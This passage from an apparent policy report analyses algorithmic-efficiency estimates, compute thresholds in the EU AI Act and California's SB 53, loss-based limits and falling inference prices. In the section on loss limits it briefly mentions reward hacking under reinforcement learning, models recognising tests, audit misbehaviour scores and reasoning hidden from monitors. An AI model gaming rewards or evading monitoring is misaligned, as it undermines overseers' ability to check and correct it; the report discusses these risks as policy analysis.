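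The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues attributed about a fifth of all progress, on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer, while Gundlach and colleagues put the share at 72 per cent. Ho and colleagues estimated a 7.2-fold efficiency gain from the Transformer and allowed it to grow only slightly with compute. The disagreement depends largely on whether the slopes that Gundlach and colleagues measured in tiny models hold in large ones.

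The estimate extrapolates a long way, from LSTM experiments that stopped below 10¹⁷ operations to the 2023 budget of about 10²². Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two slopes by 25 per cent in either direction, while holding the loss at 10¹⁶ operations to its measured value. The total gain then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The yearly factor over the eleven years varied much less, from 1.8 to 2.6, around a central estimate of 2.1. The experiments therefore support a yearly factor near 2 better than they support any particular total.

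### If compute stops growing

An invention whose efficiency gains grow with scale can look like a lasting trend. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) imagines that developers switched to Transformers in 2018, changed nothing else, and trained larger and larger models until 2025. Measured against LSTMs, efficiency would have kept improving throughout that period.

In the scaling experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, with an exponent of 0.33. Gundlach and colleagues take the compute of notable models to have grown 4.1-fold a year, which alone would have raised that advantage by about 60 per cent a year. The same models would show no such progress if measured against an ordinary Transformer. The switch to the Transformer was a one-off gain that looked like a trend because compute was growing.

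If this account is right, forecasters cannot treat compute and algorithmic efficiency as separate trends and multiply them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. A shortage of chips or electricity would slow that growth and, as a result, some of the efficiency gains.

Using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' study, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) estimates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months (3.3 times a year) between 2017 and 2025 when measured along the growth in compute. With compute held at 10¹⁸ operations, it doubled about every 13 months (1.9 times a year). Almost all of the gain at fixed compute came from the switch to Transformers, so progress there would have been even slower in the later years.

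Past trends may also underestimate future efficiency gains. Forethought, a research organisation, points out that larger training runs could let researchers discover methods that offer no advantage at today's scale. If compute growth paused after such a discovery, researchers might have more left to find than they had in the 2010s, but nobody has data on this.

There is also evidence that models can improve without larger training runs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 scores higher on a range of benchmarks. More generally, Ho writes in the Epoch AI newsletter that model capabilities rose over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Better data could explain this well, unlike scale-dependent methods.

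### Recent methods and better data

Gundlach and colleagues did not test several methods that developers now use. A reply to Byrnes's essay, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists more than a dozen from recent Chinese models, including an optimiser called Muon, which it credits with about a twofold efficiency gain. One of the study's researchers answered that it covers only 2012 to mid-2023 and that they consider the later methods important. The omission therefore does little to weaken the study's explanation of that period, but it limits what the study implies about progress since.

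Some newer evidence would strengthen the argument of Gundlach and colleagues. In a mixture-of-experts model, only part of the network works on each token, which saves compute. Gundlach and colleagues counted this as a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two later studies, one that found a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. Both found that the gain grows with scale, but they disagree considerably about its size.

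Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from data, though he notes signs that algorithms themselves were beginning to contribute more. Developers have moved from lightly cleaned web pages to text that they filter heavily, buy from experts or generate with other models. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the ability of an earlier model, BERT, with 3 per cent of its training compute. That figure excludes the compute used to train BERT.

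Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the gains from better training data and better training recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for training a model and a public collection of training text. They trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data gave a gain of 12.0 over the period, and better recipes gave 3.7.

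If those gains multiplied, the total improvement would be 44-fold. But Patel and Han measured the joint improvement at a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15-fold over six years. As in the tests by Gundlach and colleagues, multiplying the separate gains would overstate their combined effect.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Gundlach and colleagues trained their models and measured loss on the same collection of web text, so they could not detect the benefit of better text. Patel and Han measured answers to questions, where well-chosen text should help more. The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues does not separate better methods from better text, because either could help a model learn more from each token.

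Gains from data may also be hard to sustain. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han used were selected from the same web archive, and better selection can achieve only so much. Filtering may also matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text without losing what they learn from good text. AI-generated text could extend the supply, but Patel and Han did not test it.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

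The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, gives a clearer view of efficiency gains than most company data. Contributors race to train a small language model to a fixed loss on a fixed dataset, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. The contest began with a copy of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million weights. Training time fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026.

That is a 31-fold improvement in about 22 months:

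(45/1.43)^(12/22) ≈ 6.6 a year, or a halving time of about 4.4 months

Taken at face value, this rate is faster than most of the estimates above, and neither better chips nor a new dataset can explain it. But the contest began with an old recipe, and some of the early records came from methods that researchers already knew, such as rotary position encodings, which date from 2021. Part of the gain therefore came from adopting five years of earlier progress at once. Spread over the seven years since GPT-2, the same 31-fold gain is only a factor of about 1.6 a year. That is probably too low, since the 45-minute version already ran on more modern software than OpenAI had in 2019.

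The estimate for another small model is similar. According to Byrnes, nanochat, a recent open project, matched GPT-2's benchmark performance for $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes roughly divides this 600-fold saving into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from software tuned to the machine, 5 from better learning methods and 8 from better data. Methods and data together account for a factor of 40, or about 1.7 a year. The breakdown is a guess, and Byrnes reports having no experience of training language models, but the total saving is hard to reconcile with a factor of 6 a year.

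The speedrun also measures time rather than compute, so contributors can set a record by making the chips do the same arithmetic faster. In 2024, for example, one gained 9 per cent by installing a newer version of PyTorch, the software library that runs the training. These gains are limited because a chip cannot exceed its maximum speed. At large companies, they mostly offset the growing difficulty of keeping many chips busy. In the published examples collected in the reply to Byrnes, large training runs achieved between 38 and 55 per cent of peak speed from 2022 to 2025, with no clear upward trend.

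An April 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* separates people's contributions to the speedrun from those of AI agents. If agents are doing a growing share of the work, the recent pace could come from more searching as well as easier discoveries.

We could not infer how fast frontier training becomes more efficient from the speedrun, even if we measured the speedrun's progress perfectly. A 1.43-minute run on eight H100s can use at most about 10¹⁸ operations, while the frontier models of 2024 used around 10²⁵. Contributors can tune every setting to one model, one dataset and one loss, and some of those settings will stop helping at larger sizes. The contest also gives them no reason to look for methods that help only in much larger runs.

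Large training runs have problems that small ones rarely have. Patel and Han argue that many model improvements have been valuable mainly because they made it possible to use more compute, by keeping training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Such an improvement may save no time on a model that trains in under two minutes. The speedrun can therefore understate progress at the frontier by missing methods that make large runs possible, though it can also overstate progress through tuning that doesn't carry over to them.

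## Legal thresholds written in today's training compute

Several governments regulate AI models by the compute used to train them. If training a model takes more than a set number of operations, the law treats the model as potentially dangerous and gives its developer extra duties. Such a threshold depends on how much ability a given amount of compute produces, which legislators could only judge from the models of their day. If algorithmic efficiency keeps improving, the same number of operations will produce a more capable model every year, and the threshold will go out of date, much like a forecast made from a single point in time.

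### Two thresholds, a factor of ten apart

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities", which makes it a model with systemic risk (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*, consolidated text of July 2026). Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against hackers.

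The developer may contest the presumption, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the same class, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, rather than merely presuming that such a model qualifies. The developer of a frontier model must publish a report on it before release and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

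The two laws count compute differently. SB 53 counts the original training run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) and other material changes. Recital 111 of the EU Act also includes compute spent generating synthetic training data, so the same model can have a higher count in Europe. For a distilled model, the Commission's guidelines add the compute of the larger model it came from, at least when deciding whether the distilled model is general-purpose.

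Legislators in the EU and California expected their thresholds to become outdated. Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, and lists "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as possible reasons. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes 10²⁵ as the initial threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from January 2027, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them.

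The critics' first premise, that efficiency is held fixed, is therefore only partly true of these laws. The thresholds can be changed, but they stay fixed until somebody acts. In July 2026, two years after the Act came into force, the EU's threshold was still 10²⁵.

### Passing under the line

Suppose that training a model of a certain ability takes just over 10²⁶ operations, and that efficiency improves threefold a year. A developer could train an equally able model with 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. California's law would cover only the first of these three models. The EU's would cover all three, but it would not cover an equally able model trained about five weeks after the third.

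If a model needs *C* operations today, the threshold is *T* and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* a year, the time until an equally able model passes under the threshold is:

years = ln(*C*/*T*) / ln(*g*)

Published estimates of *g* run from about 1.7 to 6, which makes a large difference to how long a threshold lasts:

| Yearly efficiency factor | Years for the requirement to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ |
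|---|---|
| 1.7 | 4.3 |
| 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 1.3 |

The table also shows how much time a legislature would gain by lowering its threshold tenfold. Writing an automatic yearly reduction into the law would avoid repeated amendments, but someone would have to choose the rate. A threshold that started at 10²⁶ and fell by a factor of 1.7 a year would be 7 × 10²⁴ after five years, while one that fell by a factor of 6 a year would be 1.3 × 10²², more than 500 times lower. Because researchers know the rate so poorly, periodic review looks safer than a formula.

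Better chips make each operation cheaper, so more developers can afford to train models above a fixed compute threshold, while better algorithms allow capable models to stay below it. A threshold can thus cover too many models and too few at the same time, for instance by covering a large but weak model from a new developer while missing a smaller and more dangerous one.

Whether that matters depends on what the threshold is for. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that it is particularly important for the largest investors in compute to test their models for new risks and share what they find, because these investors reach new abilities first. A threshold meant to identify them would have to rise as the largest training runs grow.

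A compute threshold meant to control one ability, such as help with building a biological weapon, would have to fall as efficiency improves, and it would apply to more and more developers until enforcement became impractical. Pilz and colleagues therefore advise governments to prepare for dangerous abilities to become widely available, by building defences against their misuse or by intervening to slow the spread of the most dangerous ones.

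### Frontier models below 10²⁶

Until late 2026, critics of compute thresholds relied mostly on extrapolation, because the leading companies kept their training compute secret. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. He wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model abilities in recent years, and that outside estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high.

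According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one training run, even with no limit on the pace of its research. If so, California's threshold would miss pioneers, the easier group to cover, as well as the developers who catch up with them later.

The disclosure leaves some room for doubt about how far this has already happened, because Anthropic said "most" rather than "all" and did not give figures for individual models. In a forum discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), one commenter points out that the wording is consistent with the company's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶. According to a clarification reported in the same discussion, Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning. That makes it comparable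 with the count in SB 53, which also covers the later stages of training.

On the same day, Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone can miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish added that reliance on this threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the rules. Anthropic had supported 10²⁶ in SB 53 as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers.

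The argument goes against Anthropic's interest in one respect, although a company that argues for regulating its competitors invites suspicion. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his objection that this is about 100 times below the compute of leading models, roughly 10²⁷, and would burden small developers to the benefit of rich ones. Sacks spoke four days before Anthropic's disclosure. Most of the year's Claude models are within a factor of ten of the threshold, so his claim of a 100-fold gap now looks weak. His concern about small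 developers still seems reasonable, because cheaper chips will bring 10²⁵ within reach of more small companies every year.

Efficient training also complicates proposals for international agreements. One proposal discussed on backslashN's page, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that inspectors could watch every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier training needs less compute than the planners thought, a smaller cluster is enough, and smaller clusters are easier to hide.

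Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Some of the final training run's efficiency comes from compute used earlier to work out how to train the model, and a rule that counts only the final run leaves that compute out.

### Why regulators still count operations

Compute is cheap to measure and a developer knows it in advance. The count is roughly the number of chips, multiplied by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the length of the run. In an invented case, a company plans to use 20,000 chips for 90 days. Each can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that:

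20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 6 × 10²⁵

The company can work this out before training starts, and an error of 20 per cent would not change the answer under either law. The EU makes use of this by requiring a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, even if training has not finished. Tests of ability cannot give such an early warning, because there is not yet a model to test.

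A threshold also spares most developers any contact with the regulator. Nobody has to examine a model trained with 10²² operations to know that the EU's systemic-risk duties do not apply to it by default. A rough first filter is enough, provided that someone can correct its mistakes afterwards. In the EU, the Commission can add models below the threshold and exempt models above it. California's law has no comparable way to cover a dangerous model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, so an outdated threshold does more harm there.

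### Limits on pretraining loss

Kaplan made the disclosure in reply to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), who argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use pretraining loss to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. In Kaplan's summary, each company could adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

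A limit on loss would fix the main flaw of compute thresholds. If a more efficient method reaches a given loss with fewer operations, the limit still applies. A METR employee, speaking personally in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), called loss "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason. Kaplan also considers loss a far better guide to ability than training compute, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

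Loss misses whatever a model gains after pretraining. 机器之心 gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with ability measured on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Ability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of o3's advantage over GPT-4o, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

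Developers could also make their loss look worse without weakening the finished model, for instance by changing how training winds down or by training towards a slightly different objective. Customers never see the loss, so the deception would have almost no downside for the developer. Even honestly reported losses are difficult to compare between companies, because companies divide text into tokens differently and OpenAI measured its loss on its own private code.

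Kaplan also worries that developers would respond to a limit on pretraining with more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier because a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue its score by any means. Anthropic's evidence comes from four models that went through post-training together. In automated audits, the models with stronger pretraining misbehaved less, with misbehaviour scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. The difference is small, there were only four models, and the largest was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. Kaplan concedes that stronger pretraining also carries a risk, because it lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, so monitors cannot read it.

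### Tests of ability and the size of the company

Regulators could instead test directly for the abilities they fear. This is already the legal standard in the EU, where Article 51 defines systemic risk by capabilities and uses compute only as grounds for presuming them. Kaplan would use loss as an early warning and combine it with measures such as the ECI, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research. A developer has more to lose from gaming an ability score than from gaming a loss figure, because it must either weaken its product or lie about it.

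The drawback of tests is that a company may be using a model internally before outsiders have finished examining it. A poor result may also mean only that the testers did not find the right way to prompt the model. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that evaluators at METR find the abilities that matter for AI research increasingly difficult to measure. Tests also become outdated quickly, so a legal threshold written as a score on today's tests would need revision too, once models began to score near the maximum.

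A third approach is to regulate companies by their size or spending. SB 53 does this in part with its revenue test, and SB 27, a bill introduced in California in December 2026, would go further. Its strictest rules would apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past year and had trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Analyzing SB 27*, 2026). Spending covers experiments and staff as well as the final training run, so this test captures much of what a count of training operations misses. It would also exempt the small developers that Sacks wants to protect.

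Company criteria fit the pioneers that Pilz and colleagues describe, but do little about the developers who follow. A small company that reproduces a dangerous ability two years later, at a fraction of the cost, would fall below a spending threshold, just as its model might fall below a compute threshold. The $1 billion threshold is also based on a single point in time. If the cost of reaching a given ability falls tenfold, a company could reach it for $100 million and stay outside the strictest rules.

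## The falling price of a fixed ability and the rising price of the newest models

A forecast that holds today's price of inference fixed can overestimate what customers will pay if they are content with what last year's models could do, and underestimate it if they always want the newest model. The fixed-ability price, which is the lowest price at which anyone sells access to a model that reaches a given benchmark score, has fallen quickly, while the price of using the best available model has risen.

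The critics' second premise, that efficiency is improving fast, is about the price of a fixed level of ability. Their fourth premise, that heavier tasks and growth in use will not cancel the efficiency gain, depends partly on how many customers keep moving to the newest models.

### The cost of a benchmark score

Token prices alone can be misleading, because one model may need many more tokens than another to answer the same question. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) therefore calculated the cost of whole benchmark runs. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used, taken from Epoch AI's records, by the lowest token price available at the time, taken from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. Their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025 and cover three tests: GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions), a mock version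 of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (software engineering).

They dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, since few customers would choose it. For the remaining best-value models they fitted this equation:

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(score / (1 − score)) + β₂ × time in years

The score term accounts for better results costing more, so β₂ measures how the price of a given score changes over time. On GPQA Diamond, β₂ is about −1.67, which means the price fell by a factor of about 5.3 (e^1.67) each year.

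| Test | Yearly fall, best-value models | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| Mock AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | 1.6-fold |

The software result comes from only 13 prices, and its uncertainty interval includes the possibility that prices didn't fall. The rate of decline also depends on the score. On GPQA Diamond, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold.

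If the price of a given score falls 5.3-fold a year, a forecast that holds that price fixed for two years will be 28 times too high. This supports the second premise as it applies to money, at least over the period that Gundlach and colleagues measured.

### Competition, chips and algorithms

Sellers may cut prices by accepting smaller profits, so a falling price does not prove better efficiency. To separate the two, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so competition between the many companies that can offer them should keep prices close to the cost of running them. Prices for the best-value open-weight models fell by a factor of 4.6 a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7 a year on the mock AIME.

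Some of that fall came from better chips. Gundlach and colleagues used an estimate that the same amount of computing becomes 30 per cent cheaper each year, a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43. Dividing by it leaves about 3.2 a year on each test, which they attribute to algorithms. They attribute the gap between open-weight models and the rest to competition. On their figures for all best-value models, the yearly falls break down roughly as follows:

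GPQA Diamond: 5.3 ≈ 1.15 (competition) × 1.43 (chips) × 3.2 (algorithms)

Mock AIME: 11.7 ≈ 2.5 (competition) × 1.43 (chips) × 3.3 (algorithms)

The competition factor cannot last, because a company that charges 2.5 times its costs breaks even after one 2.5-fold price cut and loses money on any further cut.

"Algorithms" here means everything left over, including better training data and any fall in profits among the companies that host open-weight models. The estimate for chips matters less. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023, and using that figure would lower the GPQA remainder only from 3.2 to 3.1.

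The choice of models makes more difference. Across all open-weight models, rather than just the best-value ones, the price of reaching a given GPQA score fell only 1.2-fold a year, which leaves no decline to attribute to algorithms after the adjustment for chips. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers had other goals, such as speed. Their figure of about 3 therefore describes what a customer could gain by choosing the best-value models.

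### Why the price series disagree

Other researchers have found both much faster and much slower declines.

In 2025 Epoch AI tracked the lowest price per token among models that matched an earlier model's score on a benchmark. This price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the model to match. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell 40-fold a year. The 900-fold figure appears, from Epoch AI's data, to be for matching GPT-4o's score on the same test, which cost $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024 and $0.12 in December. That is a 60-fold fall in seven months, measured on four models, and converting it to a yearly rate requires assuming that the price would have kept falling at the same pace.

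In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of a fixed level of AI ability was falling 13-fold a year. According to Zhu (2026) in *The Price of Intelligence*, this series tracks the cost of completing a task, so it accounts for differences in how many tokens models use.

Zhu's own index falls much more slowly. It uses list prices from across the market to estimate how the price of a given level of ability changes, with ability measured on a scale built from many benchmarks. From January 2025 to July 2026, the index fell by about 40 per cent a year, with an interval from 10 to 59 per cent. Developers hardly changed the prices of existing models, and almost all the fall came from new models that were more capable than the old ones but cost about the same.

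| Series | Price it follows | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Cheapest token at a given score | 9- to 900-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Completing a task | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cheapest benchmark run at a given score | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu | List price per token at a given ability | 1.7-fold |

Part of the gap arises because Zhu's index counts tokens rather than tasks, so it leaves out the savings from models that need fewer tokens. Averaging over the whole market explains less of the gap. When Zhu followed only the cheapest model above a fixed level of ability, the price still fell by only 37 or 57 per cent a year (1.6- or 2.3-fold), depending on the level.

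The ability scale is another source of doubt. Zhu found signs that six of the benchmarks anchoring it may have leaked into models' training data. Removing them barely changes how models rank, but it changes the gaps between them, which lowers the yearly fall in price from 40 to 29 per cent.

In Zhu's central estimate, the index did not fall between January and July 2026, although the interval includes a drop of 17 per cent. Zhu also could not establish that the price per completed task fell, but that test covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data, too few to contradict the 13-fold figure.

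The second premise still holds in direction, since the price of a fixed ability is falling, but the rate of the fall is very uncertain. Over three years, a 1.7-fold yearly fall makes an ability about 5 times cheaper, and a 13-fold yearly fall makes it about 2,200 times cheaper. A business plan that depends on the rate has no reliable figure to use.

### How inference gets cheaper

A chip generates each token by reading the model's weights from memory and doing arithmetic with them. Engineers can make tokens cheaper by reducing the reading or the arithmetic, or by sharing the work across users' requests.

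A dense model uses all its weights for every token, while a sparse model, such as a mixture-of-experts model, uses only some of them. A sparse model that has 100 billion weights and uses 10 billion per token needs about a tenth of the arithmetic of a dense model of the same size, but it still needs enough memory for all 100 billion. In *The Price of Progress*, many of the best-value models at moderate and high prices are sparse, while dense models offer the best value at the lowest prices. The sparse models are often newer, which may explain part of their lead. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that each expert, or sub-network, needs a minimum size to be useful, which would limit how finely developers can divide a model.

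Storing a model's weights at lower numerical precision saves memory. An 8-bit weight also takes half as long to read as a 16-bit one, and a 4-bit weight takes a quarter as long. But coarser rounding eventually makes the answers worse, and in any case a developer can halve 16 bits only four times before reaching a single bit.

Batching spreads the cost of reading the model's weights over many users. Suppose reading them costs 100 units and the arithmetic for each user costs 1. Serving one user alone costs 101 units, but the cost per user falls to 2 units in a batch of 100 and 1.1 in a batch of 1,000. The first hundred users bring nearly all the saving, and very large batches can make everyone wait longer.

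Caching avoids processing the same text twice. It is particularly useful for agents, which resend their whole history to the model at every step. Gundlach and colleagues put cached tokens at about a tenth of the normal price. If an agent has sent 90 per cent of its input before, caching at that price cuts the input bill by 81 per cent. Even free caching could cut it by only 90 per cent, because the remaining tenth is new.

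Sparsity, lower numerical precision, batching and caching can each improve efficiency only so much, so their gains will run out once companies have fully adopted them, as happened with the move to efficient data centres in the 2010s.

Distillation has more room to lower prices, because developers can repeat it whenever a stronger model appears for the small one to imitate. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) predicts a limit here too, since a model below a certain size may lack strong general abilities however good the model it imitates. It also says that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, which would make the price of a fixed ability look lower than it is.

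A cheap model can also match an expensive one on some tasks but not others. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's budget model of July 2026, with the previous quarter's flagship. Luna did better on 7 of 10 tests of agentic and professional work. But it scored 41 per cent, against the flagship's 82, on a test of recalling details from long texts, so customers who need that recall cannot yet buy it at Luna's price.

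Models can also learn to reason in fewer tokens. In Epoch AI's example, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score roughly 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, but the total cost fell to about a third in eight months. An answer needs some minimum number of tokens, although newer models can do more reasoning within each one.

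Newer chips are the most repeatable source of savings because manufacturers keep designing them, but the gains arrive unevenly. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Measuring only the chips' computing capacity may understate the benefit for agents. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

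If every other source of savings ran out, chips improving by 49 per cent a year would make a fixed ability about 7 times cheaper in five years. If its price instead kept falling 5.3-fold a year, the rate measured on GPQA Diamond, it would become about 4,000 times cheaper over the same period.

### When a cheaper token makes a dearer task

Suppose a model answers a question with 10,000 tokens at $10 per million, which costs $0.10. Its successor costs $1 per million tokens but reasons for 200,000 tokens on the same question, so the answer costs $0.20, twice as much, even though the price per token is 90% lower.

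Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark, even as token prices generally fell. The range is rough because only five to seven models set records on each test. In one of the most expensive cases, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running o3 at its highest setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

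Higher spending also explains part of the progress in scores. When Gundlach and colleagues hold the cost of the run fixed, the yearly improvement among best-value models on GPQA Diamond falls by about half. The effect is much smaller on the other two tests. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning improved mathematics and software skills without directly making inference more expensive.

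A snapshot forecast of what a company will pay therefore needs to specify what the company will buy. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) find in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* that on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch models, a frontier model loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks, mostly to newer models from rivals. They estimate that the quality-adjusted price fell by about 70 per cent a year, but buyers who trade up like this get much of the gain as more capable models rather than smaller bills.

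Other buyers are switching to cheaper models. American businesses paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and $0.68 by September, according to data from the spending platform Ramp reported by Fortune (2026). The share of usage going to frontier models fell from 53 to 45 per cent between early August and September. Some of the fall in the average price must therefore come from a change in what businesses bought, so the average cannot be used to measure the price of a fixed ability.

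### What agents cost compared with people

Agents use far more tokens than chatbots, so they are the hardest case for the claim that heavier tasks will not cancel the savings. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord used a METR chart showing how long a task each model can complete on a given budget. He divided the budget by the length of the task to get an hourly cost, which he compared with $120 an hour for a human software engineer.

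At their most economical, the models cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour. The cost rose steeply as tasks approached the limit of what a model could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, while o3 reached $350 an hour. Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and concluded that METR's trend might overstate what models can do economically. Ord also warned that the figures for OpenAI's reasoning models might be several times too high because they relied on the prices of an older model, o1.

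Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that people also charge more for longer jobs, so a rising cost per task does not by itself make AI less competitive. If an agent takes on a task that is eight times longer and costs eight times as much, the cost is still the same fraction of what a person would charge for it. Only a rise in that fraction would show that progress depends on unsustainable spending.

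A later analysis on Redwood Research's blog estimated the cost of each successful run in METR's data from its token count and divided it by what a human would charge. For tasks near the longest that a model completes half the time, frontier models cost roughly 3 per cent of the human price, with no upward trend from older to newer models. Even when the analysis counted only successes that cost less than one thirty-second of the human price, time horizons doubled about every three months, nearly as fast as with no spending cap.

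The two analyses conflict mainly because Ord divided the maximum budget a model needs across all tasks, including unusually long ones, by the length of a shorter, typical task. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, whereas Ord's method assigns such tasks a budget of more than $10.

The spending cap is the more direct test, and it suggests that progress on METR's tasks did not depend on higher spending relative to human wages. The 3 per cent figure still understates the real bill. It excludes failures, and if they cost as much as successes, a model that succeeds half the time costs 6 per cent per completed task. It is also a median, so a few very expensive runs could raise the average well above it. Companies must also pay someone to check the work.

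On some tasks, tokens are only a small part of the cost. METR gave agents the NanoGPT speedrun and compared their results with what human contributors achieved for the same money. People needed very roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent improvement. The agents were better value than people only up to budgets of between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model. In most runs, 70 to 90 per cent of the cost went on experiments rather than on the model's tokens. If experiments make up 80 per cent of the cost, a tenfold fall in the price of tokens cuts the total by only 18 per cent.

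When cost is measured in money, the fourth premise therefore holds better per unit of work than per task or in total. Agents seem to have taken on longer jobs without becoming more expensive relative to the people who would otherwise do them. But a company's total spending can still rise if it gives agents more and longer jobs, perhaps because they are cheap.

### DeepSeek and the existing trend

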